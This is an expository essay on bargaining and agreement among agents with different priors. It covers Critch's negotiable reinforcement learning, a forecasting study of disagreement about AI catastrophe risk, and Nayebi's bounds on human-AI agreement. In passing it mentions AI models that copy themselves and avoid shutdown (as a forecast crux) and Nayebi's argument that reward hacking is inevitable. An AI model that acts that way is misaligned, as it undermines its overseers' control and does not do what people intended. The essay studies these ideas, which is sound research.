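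People with different beliefs can want the same deal for reasons that don't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make 10 million dollars or lose the initial investment of one million. She is 90% confident it will succeed but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30%, but he is willing to pay the million for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million. Both would want the deal whether the chance of success was 30% or 90%.

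Nobody has to hold the shared credence, and it need not even lie between the parties' own credences. Some economists have proposed stricter tests, but Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each party may be wrong, they may all be wrong. Their test is also easier to apply, because a regulator needs to know only the parties' utilities.

### The bookmaker and the machine

Many people draw the opposite lesson from different priors, which is that those who have them should bet with each other. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.60 in rain and Omar has 0.40. A bookmaker can buy a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains from Omar for 45 dollars and sell it to Ruth for 55. Ruth and Omar each expect to gain five dollars, but between them they lose 10 whatever the weather. If Omar sold the ticket to Ruth directly for 50, each would expect to gain 10, and the bookmaker would get nothing. (The no-trade theorem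 doesn't rule this out, because it covers trades prompted by new information, not bets that people with different priors have yet to make.)

Ruth and Omar face a sure loss only as a pair, so the loss shows that they are missing a deal both would accept, not that either of them is irrational.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what happens when people make every deal of this sort. Two players build a machine to act for them and choose its policy, a rule for what it will do after each possible series of observations. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for both players, each judging by their own credences. The efficient policies are those that maximize $w_1E_1[U_1] + w_2E_2[U_2]$ for some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $E_i$ is the expectation under player $i$'s credences.

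Before the machine has seen anything, each player's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, and each term is the probability that the player gives to the observation times the utility the player would expect after it. The machine can therefore make the best choice for each observation separately. After observing $o$, it should maximize

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o]$$

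Each player's weight is multiplied by the probability the player gave to what has happened. The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each player's wishes count, so the player who predicts better gets more of what they want. If both players have the same credences, the ratio of their weights stays the same, which gives Harsanyi's theorem as a special case.

Suppose that a machine hands out a cake to two players, Ruth and Omar, on each of two evenings. As in an example of Critch's, each player values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.8 on each day and Omar gives it 0.2, whatever the weather on the other day. The machine sees each day's weather before it hands out that day's cake, and the players start with equal weights.

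| Weather so far | Ruth's probability | Omar's probability | Ruth's share of the weight | Who gets the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Ruth |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Omar |
| Rain, rain | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | Ruth |
| Rain, dry | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | Half each |
| Dry, rain | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | Half each |
| Dry, dry | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.06 | Omar |

Ruth expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 on the first evening and 0.64 × 30 + 0.32 × 20 = 25.6 on the second, for a total of 49.6. Omar expects the same by his own credences. If the machine always split the cake, they would get 40 each. If it gave the whole cake each evening to whoever had been right about that day, each would expect 48, so both expect more when the machine keeps track of both days.

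Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a small computer game. One player wanted the machine to reach a first goal and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach a second goal and believed that a fifth of its moves would fail. The machine set off toward the second goal. After eight moves had worked, which the second player thought had only a $0.8^8$, or 17%, chance, the machine turned toward the first goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first player's weight fell to zero at the first failure.

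Desai and colleagues also simulated how much reward the second player, who loses, would expect over time. This expectation stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. The researchers note that someone in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the bargain needs a way to hold people to it.

This does not contradict Mongin's theorem. The machine respects every unanimous preference, but its utility function changes from state to state because whose utility counts depends on what happens. Critch observes that the machine acts as if one hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct.

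The result also assumes that both players know each other's credences and have finished learning from them, since a player who suspects that the other has better information may prefer to bargain for that information. Both must report their beliefs and wishes honestly, though they may gain by exaggerating. A policy that serves only one player is also efficient, so an efficient bargain may be unfair or leave a player no better off than they would be without it.

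### Whether the duel is an improvement

Suppose the two gentlemen let such a machine choose between holding the duel and cancelling it. Each man expects 0.10 from the duel and 0 from cancelling, so for any weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum is 0.10 for the duel and 0 for cancelling. Every efficient policy therefore holds the duel, although each man accepts it only because he is confident that the other will die.

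The cake bargain has a milder form of the same fault. Two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake to one person is worth 30, so the machine reduces the total whenever it gives someone the whole cake. On a single evening, Ruth would want to bet her half-cake against Omar's only if the probability of rain were above 2/3, and Omar would want to only if it were below 1/3, so the bet fails the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2013. This is a good reason not to assume that every bargain people accept benefits them, since some of the gain they expect may exist only because at least one of them is wrong.

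The economist Duffie (2014) defends such bargains in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*. If two adults know that they are betting purely because their beliefs differ, and nobody else will suffer, he sees no convincing reason for society to stop them. He also asks why a difference in beliefs should be worse than a difference in tastes, since he regards both as personal.

Duffie adds that, as with Omar and the picnic, an observer cannot always tell the two apart from people's choices. The first duellist, who has a credence of 0.85 that he will win and assigns utilities of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, behaves just like a man who thinks the odds are even but assigns 1.7 to winning and −1.5 to losing. Both have an expected utility of 0.10 from fighting. In financial markets, when a regulator accuses a trader of gambling, the trader can reply that the trade protects against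 some risk she cares about.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn the defence into a theorem about a regulator who must follow three rules:

1. Approve any trade that the parties all want if they have the same beliefs.
2. If several unrelated trades of this kind are acceptable separately, approve them together.
3. If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, approve each on its own.

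They prove that the only policy that follows all three rules is to approve every trade that the parties want. Adding two people to Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil shows why. Cai shares Ann's credence but will be almost penniless if oil is cheap, and Djal shares Bill's credence but will be almost penniless if oil is expensive. Ann can sell Cai insurance and Bill can sell Djal insurance, and the regulator approves both deals under the first rule. The second rule then requires the regulator to approve the two deals together. Everyone would end up with the same money if Ann had bet with Bill and Cai had traded with Djal, so the third rule requires the regulator to approve the bet between Ann and Bill.

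The proof works because the regulator sees only what each person has before and after, not who traded with whom. A regulator who could see the contracts would have reason to treat the two arrangements differently. Still, the theorem shows a real drawback of the no-betting test. Each insurance deal passes the test alone, but the deals fail it together, because there is no single credence under which Ann and Bill would both expect to gain.

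These replies make a better case for letting people bet than for counting every bet as a benefit. Gilboa and colleagues argued in 2004 only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. One can consistently leave two people free to bet and decline to help them do so. A government or shared machine that has to choose for both people has less use for that option, because it must decide whose beliefs to act on.

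### Questions that nobody will settle

A bet also needs an event that both people expect to see and will accept as settling the question. The duel meets this condition, as does tomorrow's rain at the station. But if two people give the same probabilities to everything a machine could observe, Critch's formula multiplies their weights by the same amount after each observation, so their relative weights never change. This would be true of a geocentrist and a heliocentrist who predicted the same positions for every planet. The two economists who disagreed about a policy had a similar problem, since no number of studies could settle their disagreement.

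People could instead bet on what they will both believe after further argument. They might do this with a moral question, for example, if each is confident of persuading the other. If neither succeeds, nobody pays, and the bet has not reduced the disagreement.

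## Experts who disagree about the risk from advanced AI

Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, so people who disagree about that risk need an earlier event to argue over. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views and asked them to find such events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their own.

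The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record in such tournaments, gave 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that they had not spent long enough on each other's arguments. The new project gave both groups much more time to do this.

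| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts are about whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This means either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year.

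### What eight weeks of argument changed

The medians moved a little closer, but not mainly because of the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which came just before the project. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

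A few sceptics reasoned as the earlier cases suggest they should. One doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, as a conciliationist might. Another thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. This sceptic concluded, as a Bayesian would, that the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold to one in ten million.

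Poor engagement does not seem to explain why the gap remained. The participants debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour calls, and the sceptics also read background material and questioned AI risk experts. Afterwards each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The result is consistent with those of other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such a project described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

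### How to score a crux

In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 cruxes and chose 37 to forecast, all but one due to resolve by about 2030. For each event $C$, the participants gave their credence that it would happen and their credence in a catastrophe, $U$, if it did. The researchers calculated the credence in $U$ if $C$ did not happen.

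Here is an invented example with two experts.

| | First expert | Second expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of $C$ | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk if $C$ happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| Risk if it does not | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The study's first measure, value of information, is how much one person expects to learn from finding out whether $C$ happens:

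$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D(p,q)$ is the average improvement in a forecaster's score from using $p$ instead of $q$ when $p$ is right. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base-10 logarithms, the question is worth 0.014 to the first expert and 0.003 to the second. But the second expert is already almost certain, so has less to learn. For the first expert, the question is worth 6% of what it would be worth to know for sure whether the catastrophe will happen. For the second, it is worth 11%.

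A question can be informative to both people without bringing them together. In the example, the gap grows if $C$ happens and shrinks if it does not, so the expected gap depends on how likely $C$ is, and the experts disagree about that too. The study combines their credences with the geometric pooling rule from the case of the two diners. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, or 25%, and the expected gap is

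$$0.25 \times 24.5 + 0.75 \times 9.5 = 13.25 \text{ points}$$

This makes $C$ a convergent crux, meaning that resolving it narrows the disagreement on average. Based on their own credences in $C$, the first expert expects the second's forecast to move to 3% on average, and the second expects the first's to move to 12%. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average.

The study's second measure, value of discrimination, is the expected fall in disagreement, but it does not use percentage points. Its measure of the disagreement between credences $p$ and $q$ can be written as

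$$(p-q)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This comes to 0.26 for the two experts now, 0.21 if $C$ happens and 0.13 if it does not. By this measure they would disagree less even if $C$ happened, although the gap in percentage points would grow. The first expert's odds are now 25 times the second's, but would be only 7 times the second's if $C$ happened. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. That is reasonable for rare events, but whether answering a question reduces disagreement can then depend on the scale used.

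### The questions that mattered

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

The pair with the median result on this question are called Yael and Blake in the study. Yael's forecast of a catastrophe is 22.9% and Blake's is 0.2%. If METR reaches that conclusion, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly changes, so the gap widens. If METR does not, Yael's falls to 19.4%. The second result is more likely, so learning the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point, mainly because several quiet years would reassure Yael.

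This is a small effect for the best question in the set. One reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Another may be that the years to 2030 reveal little about the rest of the century. The researchers also did not ask for forecasts conditional on combinations of events, which might have explained more than any single event.

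The question that most widened the disagreement was whether three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) One concerned participant, who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers said this and rise to about 34% if they did not. The sceptic in the median pair would not change their estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to say this, so the expected gap grew from 30 percentage points to about 33.

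Similarly, among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, there is probably new evidence that would convince you too, so the participants probably did not mean that they would simply copy their peers. But the two groups trusted different people, much as Ruth and Omar disagreed about whether a source was honest, so the same announcement would be evidence to one group and almost none to the other.

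Some popular topics hardly affected the forecasts. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast if the United States required testing of AI systems before release, or if its economy grew by 4% a year. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their forecasts. In both groups, some people took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is coming.

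### Where the two groups agreed

The sceptics and the concerned participants both expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

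The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up. The last row suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. But that row also partly reflects the breadth of the list, because someone who expects extinction and someone who expects widespread misery can give the same answer. The median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%.

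### What has happened since

One of the 37 questions asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI solved it in September 2026. This was much sooner than most specialists had expected even a year earlier. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

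Yet by their own forecasts from 2023, the participants should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median forecast of a catastrophe among the concerned participants was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and 24% if it did not. Among the sceptics, the medians were 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. The sceptics forecast the result better, but this is weak evidence that they are right about the risk, because neither group thought the two were closely related.

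People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, though. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered those forecasts because policymakers were paying attention. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had moved his forecasts earlier, partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

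Patel and Erdil were forecasting when AI will become very capable, not the chance of a catastrophe. The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of two hundred.

Newer surveys follow larger groups for longer. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel that began in 2025. They found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panelists forecast AI's overall impact on society and when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and updated their answers to one question from the first round. A later round, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered a catastrophe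 that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a far lower threshold than the one in the 2023 project.

Past accuracy does not yet show whether to trust superforecasters or domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

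### Which account fits

Aumann's theorem implies that different evidence alone cannot explain the participants' disagreement if they were ideal reasoners with a common prior and their forecasts were common knowledge. But real participants may have had evidence they could not share in eight weeks, such as years of experience with AI systems or with failed predictions.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups started from different priors and got little new evidence from talking. The sceptics tended to begin with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. These comparisons suggest different priors, and Bayes' rule does not determine which to use.

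Participants also represented the risk differently. Many sceptics described extinction as the result of a long chain of events that all had to go wrong, while some concerned participants described survival as the result of a long chain of events that all had to go right. If either chain has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the first description makes extinction about 3% likely and the second makes it about 97% likely. Two people who gave every step a 50% chance could therefore disagree widely about the risk because they had listed different steps. The argument over rapid economic growth looks similar, since people connected the same event to the risk in opposite ways.

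Values are harder to assess, because the study asked for credences but not utilities. Several sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People with such different credences might therefore still support the same action. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in Lex Fridman's podcast, notes that such disputes persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity. This shared aim is a reason to doubt that values explain most of the gap, but people who share it can still disagree about how much to give up for it.

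I think priors and representation fit best, and that we can't distinguish between them from the study's data. The study selected people because they disagreed, and the two groups also differed in profession, social circle and perhaps personality. It had no comparison group that spent the same two months without the discussion, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news. With 11 people on each side, chance could also have changed the rankings of many questions.

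The answers were sometimes unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. In a version that allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. People could also have imagined different events from the same words. Someone who expects dangerous AI might take "an AI resists being shut down" to mean a struggle with a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless technicality. Their forecasts would then differ even if they would respond identically to the same event.

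A single credence may also hide how little someone thinks they know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and CSET suggests reporting both figures. Many participants in the 2023 project called their forecasts speculative. If they had given ranges, some might have overlapped, and the researchers could have distinguished a confident 1% from a guess.

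## A person and an AI system trying to reach agreement

A person and an AI system can disagree, for example about whether a reply to a customer is safe to send. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. In this model, people and AI systems exchange messages until they expect nearly the same results, and Nayebi asks how many messages this takes when they start with different priors.

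### What they have to agree on

Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, introduces the framework with a human called Alice and a robot called Rob. Suppose they are judging replies to customers, and one of their objectives is that replies be harmless. A state is a full description of a reply and its circumstances, and the objective scores each state from 0 to 1. Alice may know that the customer is a child, while Rob may know that the reply contains a dosage from an unreliable website. As in Aumann's model, each agent has a prior over the states and an information partition, but here the priors may differ.

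| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | The number of agents, human and AI |
| $M$ | The number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy |
| $S_j$ and $D_j$ | The set of possible states for objective $j$, and how many there are |
| $D$ | The largest $D_j$ in upper bounds, the smallest in lower bounds |
| $f_j$ | The function that gives each state its score on objective $j$ |
| $P^i_j$ | Agent $i$'s prior over those states |
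| $\Pi^{i,T}_j$ | Agent $i$'s partition after $T$ messages |
| $\varepsilon_j$ | The largest gap that still counts as agreement |
| $\delta_j$ | The acceptable chance of a larger gap |
| $\nu_j$ | The distance between two agents' priors, found by adding up the differences in the probabilities they give to each state |

Without a subscript, $\varepsilon$ is the strictest tolerance for any objective and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failing on any of them. Agent $i$'s expectation of objective $j$, written $E^i_j$, is the average of $f_j$ under $P^i_j$ once the agent has taken in everything that $\Pi^{i,T}_j$ reveals. The agents agree if, for every pair of agents $i$ and $k$ and every objective $j$,

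$$\Pr\left(\left|E^i_j - E^k_j\right| \le \varepsilon_j\right) > 1-\delta_j$$

With $\varepsilon_j = 0.1$ and $\delta_j = 0.05$, if Alice expects a reply to score 0.8 for harmlessness, Rob must expect a score between 0.7 and 0.9, and their expectations must be this close more than 95% of the time.

Alice and Rob take turns sending each other their expectations, as the two forecasters in the example with nine weather patterns did with their credences. Nayebi equates these messages with the ratings, safety flags and choices between two replies that people provide to train current language models.

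### How many messages it takes

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

$$O\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most this, times some constant". The two terms correspond to two stages of the procedure.

In the first stage, the agents exchange expectations until a single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs. Each informative message splits a cell of some agent's partition. A partition of $D$ states can be split at most $D-1$ times, so $N$ agents can make fewer than $ND$ splits in total. If the agents can only pass messages around a ring, each split may take about $N$ messages, for a total of up to about $N^2D$ messages for each objective.

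In the second stage, the agents adopt the prior they have found and follow Aaronson's procedure for groups. If they pass messages around a ring, any given pair reaches agreement after about $N^3/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ messages. For all the pairs to agree at once, each must have a smaller chance of failure, $\delta/N^2$, which increases the factor of $N^3$ to $N^7$. Repeating the procedure for each of $M$ objectives, with the acceptable chance of failure divided among them, adds a factor of $M^3$.

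Nayebi's proof of the first stage appears to have a gap. It relies on the claim that continued disagreement must eventually produce a message that surprises one of the agents. This is true of agents with a common prior, but agents with different priors can disagree forever without surprising each other. Suppose Ruth's prior for rain is 0.40, Omar's is 0.20, each knows the other's prior, and neither has a barometer. Their announcements rule nothing out, so no cell ever splits, and no single prior can produce both 0.40 and 0.20. The upper bound therefore seems to require either that the messages keep revealing something or that the agents are willing to give up their priors.

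Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which are the number of bits that agents must exchange in the hardest cases. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Procedures covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All procedures | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Those that build a common prior first, with a limit on how much one bit can change beliefs | $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

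The proof for all procedures gives each agent a private number and makes the objective proportional to the sum of the numbers. To get within $\varepsilon$ of Rob's expectation, Alice has to learn his number to about that precision, which takes roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Nayebi multiplies this by the number of objectives and the number of pairs. Multiplying by the number of pairs is doubtful for large groups, because the agents could send their numbers to a coordinator who sends back the total, which takes about $2N$ messages, far fewer than one for every pair. This problem does not arise with one person and one machine.

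Under the lower bounds, Alice and Rob need to exchange an enormous number of bits only if there are enormously many objectives, as when every state needs its own. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, one objective requires about 7 bits and a thousand require about 7,000, which is less information than a paragraph of plain text contains. Nayebi concludes from the bounds that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the theorem does not show whether human values require that many objectives.

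### A task with a billion states

The number of states is a more serious problem. A task described by 30 yes-or-no features has $2^{30}$ states, or about 1.07 billion. For one person, one machine and one objective, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term of the upper bound is 4 × 1.07 billion, or 4.3 billion messages, ignoring the unknown constants. The second term, which depends on the accuracy required, is 128/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 5.1 million. At one message a second, the 4.3 billion messages would take 136 years, and one more feature would double that. Aaronson's bound for two agents with a common prior is 2,000 messages, regardless of the number of states.

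The difference arises because Alice and Rob no longer share a common prior, and their priors can differ in any way. They may then disagree about the relative probability of any two states, and settling one such disagreement may not help settle the next.

The last lower bound in the table also grows with $D$, so the large number is not just due to an inefficient procedure. To prove this bound, Nayebi arranges the states in a row. From each state to the next, one agent's probabilities rise by a fixed ratio and the other's fall by the same ratio, which is about 1.105 for $\nu = 0.1$. If one bit can at most triple the relative probability of two states, these agents need about 98 million bits to reach a common prior.

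However, the two agents in this proof have very different priors. With a billion states in the row, one agent gives more than 99.99% of its probability to the hundred states at one end, and the other gives as much to the hundred at the opposite end. The theorem allows this because $\nu$ is only the minimum distance between the priors. The agents are almost certain of incompatible things, so they unsurprisingly need a lot of persuading. The result does not show that a person and a machine with mildly different priors would take nearly as long to agree.

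Real people and machines also cannot do all the calculations of an ideal Bayesian. Nayebi considers agents that draw random samples from each other's priors before the conversation, then use the samples to estimate how an ideal agent would update. This can be extremely slow. Even for two agents who share a prior, with a tolerance of one half and only a loose resemblance to ideal reasoning, Nayebi's formula gives about $10^{10^{13}}$ operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$). But this is an upper bound for one method, and a better method might be much faster.

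A more basic limit of sampling is that an agent needs about a million samples to come across a dangerous state once if that state has a probability of one in a million. Nayebi proves that sampling methods can need at least about $1/\nu$ samples when two priors differ only over a rare state. From this, Nayebi argues that when there are very many states and limited samples, it is inevitable that AI systems will reward hack, meaning that they score well on the measure they were trained on without doing what people wanted.

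Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on and concentrating tests on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of every state. Nayebi adds in the 2025 version that agreement can be practical even with many states if beliefs about them have a simple structure. For example, if Alice and Rob both thought the 30 features were independent, each could state their whole prior with 30 probabilities instead of a billion.

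### Debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Nayebi presents two earlier proposals for alignment as special cases of the framework. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot work toward the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

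In Nayebi's comparison, debate covers only one objective, requires exact agreement ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0$) and depends on a correct, unbiased judge, though it does not assume a common prior. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning allows approximate agreement, but it also covers only one objective, and it assumes a common prior and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Nayebi's framework has none of these restrictions.

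The framework describes what the participants tell each other better than their reasons for doing so. In a debate, the two AI systems try to get opposite verdicts from the judge, and the debate is meant to lead the judge to the right one. Nayebi's agents report honestly, and they count as agreeing even if they are wrong.

### Calibration instead of a shared prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols*, a 2024 paper by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, does not assume a common prior or perfect Bayesian reasoning. Its main example is a doctor who works with a prediction program. The program has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

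Suppose they have to predict whether each patient will be back in hospital within a month. For one patient, the conversation might go like this:

| Round | Speaker | Chance that the patient returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program | 70% |
| 2 | Doctor | 40% |
| 3 | Program | 60% |
| 4 | Doctor | 50% |

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, they have now agreed. They later find out whether the patient returned, then repeat the procedure with the next patient.

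The program's 60% in round 3 has to meet a condition called conversation calibration. Take all the patients for whom the doctor said 40% in round 2 and the program replied with 60%. Of these patients, 60% must actually return. In general, let $G$ be the set of patients for whom the conversation reached a given round, the doctor had just given a particular number and the program replied with a particular number. The condition is

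$$\sum_{t \in G} (p_t - y_t) = 0$$

where $p_t$ is the program's prediction for patient $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. The doctor has to meet the same condition with respect to the program.

An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but the condition is much weaker than full Bayesian reasoning because it concerns only the last two numbers, not the whole conversation. If both parties round to the nearest 10%, there are only 121 pairs of numbers to monitor in each round. Existing algorithms can do this, and Collina and colleagues show how to add them to any prediction program.

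Calibration leads to agreement because the predictions become more accurate each time the two disagree. Of the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the program replied with 60%, 60% return. The average squared error is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28 for the doctor's prediction and 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 for the program's. The error falls by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the predictions. The rest of the argument is like Aaronson's, with the average error in place of the average squared credence, and it gives the same bound. For all but a share $\delta$ of the patients, the doctor and the program agree within $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. Longer conversations also end in more accurate predictions.

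In another version, the doctor and the program each name the treatment they rate best instead of giving percentages, and they agree once each rates the other's choice almost as high as their own. This takes at most $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, or 200 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, with $\varepsilon$ now measured in utility. Larger groups can also use the protocol, without anyone having to speak more often than in a pair.

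None of these bounds depends on the number of states, because calibration concerns the numbers that people and programs give. But the guarantee is weaker than Nayebi's in one way, since it holds over a long series of cases and not for any particular conversation. The protocol also replaces the common prior with a common record of outcomes, so it suits questions whose outcomes can be observed soon and often, such as whether a patient returns to hospital. No such record would exist for the risk of human extinction, and the harmlessness of a reply may have no observable outcome. Another difficulty is that the algorithms can correct the program's calibration but not the doctor's.

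### When agreement combines what both sides know

The protocol guarantees that the final predictions are better than either side's first ones, but not that they are as good as the two could make by sharing all their information. As with the two coins, both may settle on 50% even when their combined information gives the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition that excludes such cases. The condition is that whenever some rule using both sides' information can predict better than always guessing the average, some rule using only one side's information must also do at least slightly better.

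Suppose a patient's risk depends on the sum of two scores, one from laboratory results, which the program has, and one for frailty, which the doctor judges. If the sum rises and falls with the risk, at least one of the scores must also do so by itself, so the condition holds. The condition fails if patients are in danger only when they have exactly one of two warning signs, and the program sees one sign and the doctor sees the other. Each sign alone could then be useless for predicting danger.

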